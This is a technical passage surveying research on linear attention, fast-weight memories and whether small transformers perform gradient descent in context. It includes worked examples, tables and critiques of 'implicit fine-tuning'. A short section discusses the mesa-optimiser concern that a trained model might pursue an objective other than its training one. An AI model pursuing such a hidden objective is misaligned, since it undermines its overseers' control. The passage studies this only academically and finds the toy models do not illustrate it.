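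On English-to-German translation, they compared only the feature maps, using BLEU, which scores the overlap with human translations. The ordinary transformer scored 27.7, and the map of Katharopoulos and colleagues scored 26.8 with 64 features. DPFP scored 26.9 with 256 features and 27.1 with 512. FAVOR+ depended most on size. It scored 24.4 with 64 features and 25.3 with 256, but matched the transformer's 27.7 with 512.

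The delta rule's main test was on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A model that always narrowed the next word down to 30 equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 30. The smaller models had 40 million parameters and a context of 256 words, and the larger ones had 90 million parameters and a context of 384 words.

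| Model | Update | Perplexity, smaller | Perplexity, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none (softmax) | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear transformer | additive | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear transformer | delta | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Performer | additive | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Performer | delta | 37.2 | 31.8 |

The delta rule closed two thirds of the linear transformer's gap to softmax attention at the smaller model size and a little under half at the larger. It reduced speed only slightly, from 66,000 words per second to 63,000.

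It is less clear that capacity was the problem. The heads of the smaller linear transformer had keys with only 16 entries, far too few to retrieve each of the 256 words of context exactly. But when Schlag and colleagues gave additive models 256 features, one for each word, the models did no better than the linear transformer with 16. The researchers suggest that predicting text may not require exact retrieval.

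The additive and delta-rule models differed most when they carried their fast weights from one stretch of text to the next without clearing them. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta-rule model reached 29.4, slightly better than with a limited context. Its memory held about 131,000 numbers, in a 32 by 32 matrix for each of 8 heads in each of 16 layers. Schlag and colleagues compared this model with Transformer-XL, a softmax transformer that keeps states from earlier stretches of text. With a memory of the same size, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 65.5. It needed eight times as much memory to reach 30.1, and with 48 times as much it outperformed the delta-rule model, reaching 25.5.

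### The dual form

The regrouping also works in reverse, turning a weight matrix back into a list. This gives the dual form of a trained linear layer, which Irie and colleagues used to study ordinary training. Let the error signal $e_i$ be minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for the input $x_i$. After $T$ examples, the layer computes

$$W x_* = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i x_i^\top\Big)x_* = W_0 x_* + \sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i\,(x_i^\top x_*)$$

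This has the same form as the formula for one step of linear regression, but it holds for any loss, any number of steps, and each linear layer in a deep network.

The dual form's list of keys and values is far too large for practical use. Irie and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, for 3,000 steps of 128 images each. A middle layer with 800 inputs and 800 outputs has 640,000 weights, while its dual form has 384,000 key-value pairs, or about 614 million numbers. But the dual form shows which training examples contribute to a prediction. Irie and colleagues added up the attention weights for each digit. Among test images the network classified correctly, the digit with the highest total was the correct one for 75.1% in the first layer and 84.7% in the last. The totals leave out the error signals, so they only partly explain the predictions.

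The dual form erases nothing, so forgetting is a failure of retrieval. Irie and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network first on digits and then on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case, the network classified a clear "1" as a "3". The image still matched the stored images strongly, but in the last layer it matched dresses most strongly, which were class 3 of the clothing set. If attention could skip the clothing examples, the network would classify digits as well as before. This is the same interference as in the fast-weight memory, where writing at $(0.6, 0.8)$ changed the value at $(1, 0)$.

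The dual form proves that a layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to linear attention. The converse holds only in a trivial sense, because the additive rule is a gradient step on the loss $-v_t^\top W k_t$ whatever the values are, so we can always read the values in an attention layer as error signals. Saying that attention performs gradient descent is informative only if the values are errors on the task in the prompt, which the design does not guarantee.

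### Where softmax attention departs from the matrix

Most language models use softmax attention, which stores every key and value separately. Katharopoulos and colleagues already noted the obstacle to summing them into a matrix: the feature map that reproduces the exponential exactly has infinitely many entries. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, make this concrete by expanding the exponential as a series:

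$$\exp(k^\top q) = 1 + k^\top q + \frac{(k^\top q)^2}{2} + \frac{(k^\top q)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Each term corresponds to a fast-weight memory. The second term, $k^\top q$, gives linear attention. The squared term gives a memory whose keys contain all products of two entries of the original key, the cubed term gives one with all products of three, and so on. If keys and values have 64 entries each, the matrix for linear attention has 4,096 numbers. The matrix for the squared term has about 262,000, and the one for the cubed term has 16.8 million, as many as the keys and values of 131,000 tokens. Softmax attention is therefore a fast-weight memory only as an infinite sum of ever larger matrices, and the practical way to compute it is to store the keys and values of the tokens.

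The higher terms matter more as the scores get larger. At a score of 0.1 the exponential is 1.105 and the first two terms give 1.1, but at a score of 5 the exponential is 148 and the first two terms give 6. Linear attention is therefore a good approximation when a head's attention is spread evenly, and a very poor one when it is concentrated on a single token. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) cites Mongaras and Larson for the finding that accuracy approaches that of softmax as terms are added, and notes that more terms take more memory.

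The softmax denominator is another difference, because it depends on the query and so does not correspond to any change in $W$. It seems to matter less in practice. Mongaras and Larson trained language models of about 300 million parameters in which they replaced the denominator with a rescaling of the output vector to a standard length. On three text datasets, the loss closely followed that of ordinary softmax attention. This suggests that linear attention performs worse mainly because it lacks the exponential, not because its weights fail to sum to one.

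A better way of summarising the context would not remove the obstacle either. In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) prove that any method that computes softmax attention for every possible input, even approximately, needs memory proportional to the number of tokens $n$ times the dimension $d$, provided that $d$ is at least of the order of $\log n$. Their proof stores arbitrary bits as values under nearly orthogonal keys, whose overlaps are at most 0.1. There can be far more than $d$ such keys. Querying with a greatly lengthened copy of one key makes the softmax concentrate on that key's value. Every value can be recovered this way, so the memory must contain all the bits. With 1,000 keys, the right one receives at least 99.9% of the weight. In linear attention, the right key would have a score of about 1, while overlaps of 0.1 with the 999 others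 could add up to almost 100. The theorem covers the worst case, and Haris and Onak expect compression to work best when it exploits the structure of actual data.

Storing tokens separately also has a disadvantage, because softmax attention cannot overwrite an earlier value. If a context assigns 5 and then 3 to exactly the same key, both entries receive equal attention weights, and a head can at best return their average, 4. To return the latest value, the model has to make the keys differ, for example by including positional information in them.

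Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, offer another interpretation of softmax attention as memory, one that needs no finite matrix of fast weights. They treat the keys as stored patterns and the query as a state $\xi$ that moves towards them. Let $\gamma$ be the factor that multiplies the scores, $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ in a transformer. Each update lowers an energy:

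$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma\, k_j^\top \xi) + \frac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi + \text{constant}, \qquad \xi_{\text{new}} = \sum_j \alpha_j k_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ are the softmax weights for the query $\xi$. Multiplying the result by a value matrix gives transformer attention. The gradient of $E$ is $\xi - \sum_j \alpha_j k_j$, so the update is one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. Softmax attention therefore performs a kind of gradient descent on the query, while the stored pairs stay the same. The energy measures how well the query fits the stored keys, not how well a model predicts targets from inputs. The update is therefore a form of retrieval and does not support the claim that attention fits a model to the examples.

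The Hopfield view accounts for the larger capacity. The number of patterns a classical Hopfield network can store is roughly proportional to $d$. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the capacity of their network grows exponentially with $d$, and that one update is usually enough to retrieve a well-separated pattern. The guaranteed capacity is still modest at small sizes, with the formula giving only about 11 patterns for one of their settings with 75 dimensions. They also find that transformer heads do not always retrieve single patterns. Heads in the first layers mostly average over all tokens, and heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets. When a head averages broadly, its scores differ little and a finite matrix comes close to softmax, so the fast-weight reading probably fits some heads of a language model much better than others.

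## Gradient descent inside small transformers trained on regression, 2022–2023

Attention and gradient descent share a formula, but attention fits a model to the examples in a prompt only if its value vectors contain the model's errors on those examples. In 2022, researchers began looking for this behavior in small transformers trained on regression problems, where they could calculate exactly what gradient descent would predict and compare it with the transformer's output.

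### A new function in every prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the design that most of this work follows. For each prompt, they drew a random weight vector $w$ with 20 entries and random inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, all from a standard normal distribution, and calculated the targets $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The transformer read inputs and targets in turn and had to predict each target from its input and the earlier pairs. Since every prompt had a new $w$, storing one function in the slow weights would not help. The model used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It was trained from scratch, without any text, on 64 prompts per step for 500,000 steps.

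Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always answers 0 has an average error of 1. They compared the transformer with least squares, the classical method of choosing the weights that minimize squared error on the examples. With 20 examples, least squares can determine all 20 weights, so its error is 0. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

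Memorisation cannot explain the model's low error. Training covered 32 million weight vectors, and always using the best one would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 different weight vectors. It did about as well as the original, although the best of those 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5.

They then examined how the prediction changes as the new input changes. The derivative of a linear function with respect to its input is its weight vector, so the derivative of the prediction shows which weights the model has in effect inferred. With at least 20 examples, this derivative pointed almost exactly in the direction of $w$, and with fewer it pointed towards the part of $w$ that the examples determine. The model also predicted fairly well on prompts unlike those in training, such as those with noisy targets or a new input from a region that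 contained none of the examples.

Other transformers learned other types of function in the same way. For linear functions with only 3 of 20 weights non-zero, a transformer beat least squares and matched Lasso, a method designed for such cases. For functions computed by small neural networks, one did about as well as a network of the same design trained on the examples by explicit gradient descent. For decision trees, one did better than the standard algorithms.

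These experiments show that transformers can learn to learn, but not how they do it. Gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution after enough steps, but so do several other methods, some of which Akyürek and colleagues tested on similar tasks. One of Garg and colleagues' simple baselines averages the products $y_i x_i$ and uses the result as the weight vector, which is a single gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. The transformer did far better than this baseline, so if it uses gradient descent, it must take more than one step.

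### Matrices that make one layer a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down slow weights that perform gradient descent and then checked whether training arrives at them. In their construction, each example is one token that contains the input and the target, $h_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The new input has the token $(x_*, -W_0 x_*)$, where $W_0$ is the starting point of gradient descent. The attention has no softmax and a single head, with these matrices:

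$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the target, so the score between example $i$ and token $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix deletes the input and puts $W_0 x_i - y_i$ in place of the target. This is $-e_i$, the error of the starting model on example $i$ with its sign reversed. The layer multiplies values by scores, adds them up, scales the sum by $\eta/N$ and adds the result to the old token. The upper entry $x_j$ stays the same, and the lower entry changes from $y_j$ to

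$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ is exactly the change that one gradient step makes. For the new input, the lower entry becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_*$. A final trained matrix can reverse the sign to give the updated model's prediction.

Suppose there are two examples, input 1 with target 2 and input 2 with target 4, so the correct weight is 2. Gradient descent starts at $W = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.2. The errors are 2 and 4, so the first step adds $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$ to $W$, and the prediction for a new input of 3 is then 3.

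In the attention layer, the tokens are $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 0)$. The new input has scores of 3 and 6 with the two examples, whose values are $-2$ and $-4$. The layer adds $0.1 \times (-2 \times 3 - 4 \times 6) = -3$ to the lower entry of the third token. Reversing the sign gives 3 again.

The layer also updates the examples' lower entries from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the errors that remain at $W = 1$. A second layer with the same matrices can therefore take the next gradient step. It adds $0.1 \times (-1 \times 3 - 2 \times 6) = -1.5$ to the third token, and the prediction becomes 4.5. The true answer is 6, and each further layer halves the remaining error.

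| Lower entry of the token | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with input 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Example with input 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| New input 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Implied weight $W$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

This process changes only the tokens. It does not store the matrix $W$, which is the linear model that would give the same predictions.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues prove the general case in *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (2023). If gradient descent starts at zero, the lower entries of the examples after any number of layers equal the errors after the same number of gradient steps. They add that the new input must not attend to itself. Doing so would be harmless in the first layer, where its lower entry is 0, but the second layer would treat the entry $-3$ as a target, and the prediction in the example would be 1.8 instead of 4.5.

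The construction also needs examples to attend to each other in both directions, but most language models process text from left to right. The first example then cannot attend to the second, so its lower entry falls only to 1.8 in the first layer, and the prediction after two layers is 4.74. This happens to be closer to the true value, but it is no longer the result of gradient descent on all the examples. Ding and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, adding layers leads to the result of online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once, one at a time. Their equations for this limit amount to the delta rule with a write strength that stores each new pair exactly. If the targets are noisy, the final model therefore fits the noise in the last example, however many examples came before.

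A single layer that starts at $W_0 = 0$ is only weak evidence for gradient descent, because its values contain only the targets, as in an associative memory. Von Oswald and colleagues note that such a layer is also equivalent to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that weights known targets by how similar their inputs are to the new input. They consider this description too limited because it fits only a single layer, while several layers can reduce the error step by step.

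### What training finds in a single layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with 10 examples, each pairing a 10-dimensional input with a one-number target. The input entries lay between −1 and 1, the targets had no noise, and every training step used new tasks. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent from $W = 0$, using the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks.

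On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and gradient descent made almost the same predictions. The derivatives of their predictions with respect to the new input also matched closely in direction and size, so both methods had inferred nearly the same linear model from each set of examples.

Different algorithms can still agree on familiar data, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ affect the output, and multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this rescaling, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer whose weights were the average of the two had the same loss as either, whereas averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways would normally produce a worse network.

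On inputs larger than those used in training, the loss of the trained layer rose quickly, and so did the loss of gradient descent. A learning rate that suits inputs between −1 and 1 is too high for larger ones, so a single step overshoots. This shared failure is better evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than good performance by both would be, because an exact least-squares solver would also have handled the larger inputs well.

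Finally, von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it with only one application per task. With unscaled updates, both the layer and gradient descent diverged. When they scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications, with identical loss curves.

How closely a trained layer matches gradient descent depends on how varied its training data is. A layer trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, but layers trained on more than 2,048 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

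### Why a single linear layer learns this

Three papers from mid-2023 explain the result mathematically. They all study one single-head linear attention layer in which tokens pair inputs with targets. The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is averaged over infinitely many random tasks.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) assumes linear targets with added noise and inputs that vary equally in all directions. It proves that any weights that minimize a linear attention layer's loss make the layer perform one gradient step from zero. The proof begins with the best predictor of any kind, which for these tasks is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, but the layer can only multiply and add, so it has to approximate the ridge solution.

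The proof then uses two symmetries. Rotating all the inputs, or reversing the sign of all the targets, produces a task that is just as likely as the original. Therefore, replacing the ridge solution in the loss with $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, the result of one gradient step, changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can produce this vector exactly, and it minimises the loss by doing so.

The same argument works when the targets come from random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights, as long as these functions have the same symmetries. The best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression, even though no linear model fits the data. In this setting, the algorithm depends more on the layer's limits than on the task.

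Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, drop the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions, but assume targets without noise. The optimal layer then performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix and so takes larger steps in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the inputs along the $i$-th of their principal directions. The step size in that direction is

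$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, the step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which compensates for the unequal variances. With few examples, the second term makes the steps smaller. For example, if the variances are 4 and 0.25, the step sizes would be 0.25 and 4 with unlimited data, but about 0.23 and 2.1 with 20 examples.

If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and all variances are 1, as in the linear tasks of Garg and colleagues, the step size is $N/(N + d + 1)$ in every direction. The average squared error, on their scale, is then $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best single linear layer would have an error of 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for their 12-layer transformer.

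Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training reaches the optimum, which neither of the papers above does. Their proof is for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires sufficiently small starting weights with a particular structure, in which the parts of the matrices that the solution does not use are zero. They leave other starting points for future work.

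Zhang and colleagues also calculate the trained layer's error on new prompts. If training prompts have $N$ examples and test prompts have $M$, the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order $1/M + 1/N^2$. Some of this extra error remains however large $M$ is, because the slow weights contain step sizes tuned to prompts of length $N$.

Given long enough prompts, the trained layer comes close to the best linear predictor even when the targets are noisy or nonlinear. It fails when the input distribution changes, because the step sizes come from training and not from the prompt. If all the example input vectors are twice as long as in training, the layer infers weights about four times too large. Training a single linear layer on prompts with many different input distributions does not solve this. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger transformers with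 softmax were more robust, especially after such varied training.

| Paper | Inputs | Targets | Result for one linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | normal, equal variances | linear with noise, or nonlinear with symmetries | every optimum is one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | normal, any variances | linear, no noise | one preconditioned step is optimal |
| Zhang and colleagues | normal, any variances | linear, no noise | gradient flow reaches the optimum from suitable starting weights |

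Mahankali and colleagues also treat unequal variances, under a different assumption about the random weight vectors, and again find a preconditioned step.

### Deeper models and GD++

With more than one layer, trained transformers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues first applied one linear layer twice, with the same weights each time. The trained model had a lower loss than two gradient steps, and its predictions aligned less well with them than early in training. A variant that they named GD++ matched it. In GD++, each layer changes the inputs as well as the targets:

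$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs of the examples, and $\gamma$ is a number learned in training. An attention layer can make this change along with the gradient step if its value matrix passes on the inputs instead of deleting them.

The change helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The learning rate has to be low enough for the direction with the greatest variation, which slows progress in the others. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, a measure of the variation in one direction, GD++ replaces it with $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces large eigenvalues more than small ones. In tasks with 100 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 2.87 and 17.2, and the trained two-layer models used $\gamma = 0.029$. By the formula, the new eigenvalues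 lie between about 2.4 and 5.1, so the largest possible ratio between two of them falls from 6.0 to 2.1.

A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer also matched GD++ almost perfectly, but only after von Oswald and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for every layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss, possibly because factors can move between layers in more ways than their simple correction allowed for. The predictions of the model and GD++ also diverged on inputs far from the training range. For deep models whose layers do not share weights, the evidence is therefore mainly that they behave like GD++ on data similar to their training data.

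The theory is also weaker for deep models. Ahn and colleagues prove that a two-layer model is optimal when it performs two gradient steps with a separate step size for each input coordinate, but only for inputs of equal variance and under strong restrictions on the weights. For more layers, they identify critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero or can get arbitrarily close to zero. These points need not be minima, and they show that there can be several. At one family of these points, the model performs a preconditioned form of GD++, which becomes GD++ itself when the inputs have equal variance. When they trained three-layer models on 5-dimensional tasks, the weights approached the predicted form and the loss fell almost to zero.

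*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analyses a linear transformer that applies the same layer twice to two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so the model does not follow the direction of steepest descent.

### Nonlinear functions, separate tokens and softmax

All the models so far fit a linear relationship between inputs and targets. To fit nonlinear ones, von Oswald and colleagues put an MLP in front of the attention layer. The MLP turns the input $x$ into features $m(x)$, and the attention layer can then take a gradient step on the error of the prediction $W m(x)$, which is linear in the features but not in $x$.

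"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" tested a transformer containing an MLP on sine waves. Each task contained 10 points from a wave with a random height and phase, and the model had to predict another point on the same wave. The paper compared the transformer with an ordinary neural network whose last layer takes one explicit gradient step on the 10 points. The rest of this network had been trained to make that step as useful as possible. Before the step, both models predicted nearly the same average curve, and after it, nearly the same sine wave. The transformer's MLP is part of the slow weights and does not change with the prompt, so gradient descent in this model only recombines features learned in earlier training.

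Another simplification is that inputs and targets share a token. If they arrive separately, as words do in a prompt, the model must first combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can do this by using positional information to copy each target into its input's token. They then trained a two-layer model on separate tokens. It matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss fell to that of gradient descent, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the next token, which suggests that the layer had learned to copy. The second layer would then carry out the gradient step.

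This model learned only when its first layer had a softmax, which makes it easy to select a single token. Softmax is a disadvantage in the layer that performs the gradient step. A softmax layer with one head could not match gradient descent, even after von Oswald and colleagues tuned its training. They explain this with the approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for a small score $s$, which shows that each example contributes an unwanted constant in addition to its score. A second head can subtract the constant. For a score of 0.1, $e^{0.1} - e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.2003, almost exactly twice the score. The weights of trained two-head layers followed this pattern, and these layers came much closer to gradient descent but did not quite reach its loss.

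Rescaling the vectors before attention, which is standard in language models, also worsened both the predictions and the match with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that such losses hardly matter in large models. Still, adding back the parts of an ordinary transformer removes the near-exact agreement that makes the linear experiments convincing.

### Predicting the next element of a sequence

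In the regression experiments, every prompt was a list of examples, so training directly rewarded the model for learning from examples. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to this by training the model to predict the next vector at each step of a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$. Each sequence had its own random matrix, and each vector was that matrix times the previous vector, plus noise.

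Although nobody has labelled any examples here, each pair of neighbours can serve as one, with $s_j$ as the input and $s_{j+1}$ as the target. The inner loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \lVert W s_j - s_{j+1} \rVert^2$$

A single linear layer can take a gradient step on this loss at all positions at once, provided that each token also contains the previous vector. Simply stacking such layers is inefficient, because attention runs only from left to right. The researchers therefore proposed that deep models use their layers in another way, based on the formula for regularised least squares:

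$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} s_{j+1} s_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} s_j s_j^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} s_t$$

The first bracket is the matrix that an additive fast-weight memory would build. The second bracket includes $1/\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and its inverse corrects for overlaps between the stored vectors. Most layers would approximate this inverse applied to $s_t$, each improving slightly on the last, and a single gradient step would then give the least-squares prediction. In the example with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 4, the first bracket is $2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 10$ and the second, without the penalty, is $1 + 4 = 5$. For the new input 3, applying the inverse gives $3/5 = 0.6$, so the prediction is $10 \times 0.6 = 6$, the exact answer.

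The evidence from single layers was again very strong, because a trained linear layer matched one gradient step almost exactly when its tokens already contained neighbouring vectors. Models with six linear layers were harder to interpret. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe each head of such a model with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy, but could not translate this description into a known form of gradient descent.

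Linear probes were trained to predict two quantities from a transformer's hidden vectors: the next vector in the sequence, and the current vector multiplied by the inverse in the formula. Both sets of probes became more accurate from layer to layer and with more context, as the proposed algorithm predicts. The same pattern appeared in complete transformers with seven layers, softmax and MLPs. Their first layer attended almost only to the current and previous vectors, and a probe could recover the previous vector from its output. The first layer had therefore learned to pair inputs with targets, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

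To test how much the softmax mattered, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made almost no difference, but a linear layer could not imitate the first. They see this as evidence that induction heads don't explain the later layers, because an induction head copies what followed the closest match earlier in the context, and finding that match requires a sharply focused softmax.

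The accuracy of complete transformers with three and seven layers also improved with context in almost the same way as that of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the agreement more convincing. But similar accuracy does not prove that two methods work alike, and a probe can show that a layer contains certain information but not that later layers use it. Any algorithm that gradually improves its predictions would make good predictions easier to read from deeper layers. The probes for the inverse are more specific, though other methods of solving least squares also need the inverse.

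In a test resembling few-shot prompting, the seven-layer model received regression examples as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ without further training. Its error fell as the number of examples grew, but only after an initial rise. The model had learned to pair all neighbours, so it treated $x_2$ as a target for the unrelated $y_1$. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a separator token and placed it between examples, the predictions improved considerably. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error, but language is very different from these sequences, which consist of continuous vectors generated by a simple rule that least squares can recover.

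### What "mesa-optimiser" means in these experiments

Von Oswald and colleagues call such trained models mesa-optimisers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for trained models that themselves run an optimisation process. The term emphasises that this process results from training. In contrast, designers build the optimisation into a delta-rule layer, which takes gradient steps, and into von Oswald and colleagues' mesa-layer, which solves the least-squares problem directly.

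The small transformers' inner loss is the squared prediction error on the context, the same kind of error that training reduces. So they don't illustrate the concern of Hubinger and colleagues that a trained model might pursue an objective different from the one used to train it. They optimise a linear map that lasts for one prompt, and nothing in the experiments involves plans or preferences about the outside world. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a concrete toy model of mesa-optimisation and say that its role outside such controlled settings needs more work.

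The word "optimiser" fits deeper models better than it fits a single layer that starts from $W_0 = 0$. The single layer multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern, without computing an error or comparing possible solutions, whereas each layer of a deeper model reduces the error left by the previous layers.

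## The claim that language models fine-tune themselves on the prompt, 2022–2024

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Damai Dai and colleagues applied the gradient-descent explanation to GPT models, which are trained on ordinary text instead of regression examples. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which the attention layers compute and apply an update as the model processes the examples, much as training on them would. They tested the idea on existing language models and real language tasks.

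### Splitting attention into two parts

Dai and colleagues consider one attention head near the end of a few-shot prompt. They drop the softmax and the scaling factor, which leaves a plain sum over tokens. They then split this sum into the tokens of the new input and the tokens of the examples:

$$o = \sum_{j \in \text{input}} v_j\,(k_j^\top q) + \sum_{j \in \text{examples}} v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q$$

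Here $W_0$ is the sum of the outer products $v_j k_j^\top$ over the new input, and $\Delta W$ is the same sum over the examples. Without examples, only $W_0$ would remain, so Dai and colleagues treat it as the initial weights and $\Delta W$ as an update. In the dual form of a layer trained by gradient descent, the update is also a sum of outer products, with error signals in place of attention's values. By analogy, they call the values "meta-gradients".

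Dai and colleagues treat the attention values as error signals, but they name no loss that has these values as its gradients. In any linear attention layer, values can be labeled this way whatever they contain, so the same algebra applies to any text. If we call the first half of a recipe the examples and the second half the input, the first half also produces a "meta-gradient" update. In a few-shot prompt, even the arrows and line breaks contribute outer products to the update. The derivation therefore shows that examples act like a change of weights in a head without softmax, but not that this change reduces any error.

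Blaine, who runs the discussion group AI Safety Tokyo, objected that by this reasoning every transformer performs gradient descent, whatever it has learned. Blaine made the objection in a post on the forum LessWrong titled "No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space".

The split isolates the effect of the examples only in the first layer. In later layers, the vectors of the new input already contain information from the examples, so $W_0$ is no longer the matrix the model would have without them.

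The softmax causes the other problem. Let $Z_0$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores over the new input, and $Z_E$ the sum over the examples. If $o_0$ and $o_E$ are the outputs that each group of tokens would give alone, the head returns

$$o = \frac{Z_0}{Z_0 + Z_E}\,o_0 + \frac{Z_E}{Z_0 + Z_E}\,o_E$$

If three quarters of the attention goes to the examples, the original output keeps only a quarter of its weight. The examples therefore replace part of the original computation, whereas in the formula without softmax they only add to it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their linear version.

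### A fine-tuning procedure designed for the comparison

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues designed a restricted form of fine-tuning to resemble in-context learning as closely as possible. It changes only the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and takes one gradient step on each example from the prompt, in the same order and format.

"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" lists four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share: both perform gradient descent, learn from the same examples, process them in the same order, and act through the keys and values of attention. Blaine replied that the first property restates the paper's thesis, and that the others follow from the design of the fine-tuning procedure.

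The formulas also differ in one respect. Without softmax, a head with fine-tuned matrices computes

$$(W_V + \Delta W_V)\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{input}} h_j h_j^\top\Big)(W_K + \Delta W_K)^\top q$$

Every term in this expression contains the vectors $h_j$ of the new input, so fine-tuning changes how the head processes its tokens. A few-shot prompt instead gives the head additional tokens to process. The two could still have similar effects, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

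The experiments used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and at most 32 examples per task. For each task, Dai and colleagues chose the set of examples and the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy. The smaller model achieved the following accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | In context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment, 2 classes | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
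| SST-5 | sentiment, 5 classes | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR | sentiment of reviews | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj | subjective or objective | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews | topic of news articles | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB | does one statement follow from another? | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

The larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 76.9% on SST-2 after fine-tuning and 95.0% with in-context learning. Fine-tuning did better only on CB, where it got one more of the 56 validation examples right.

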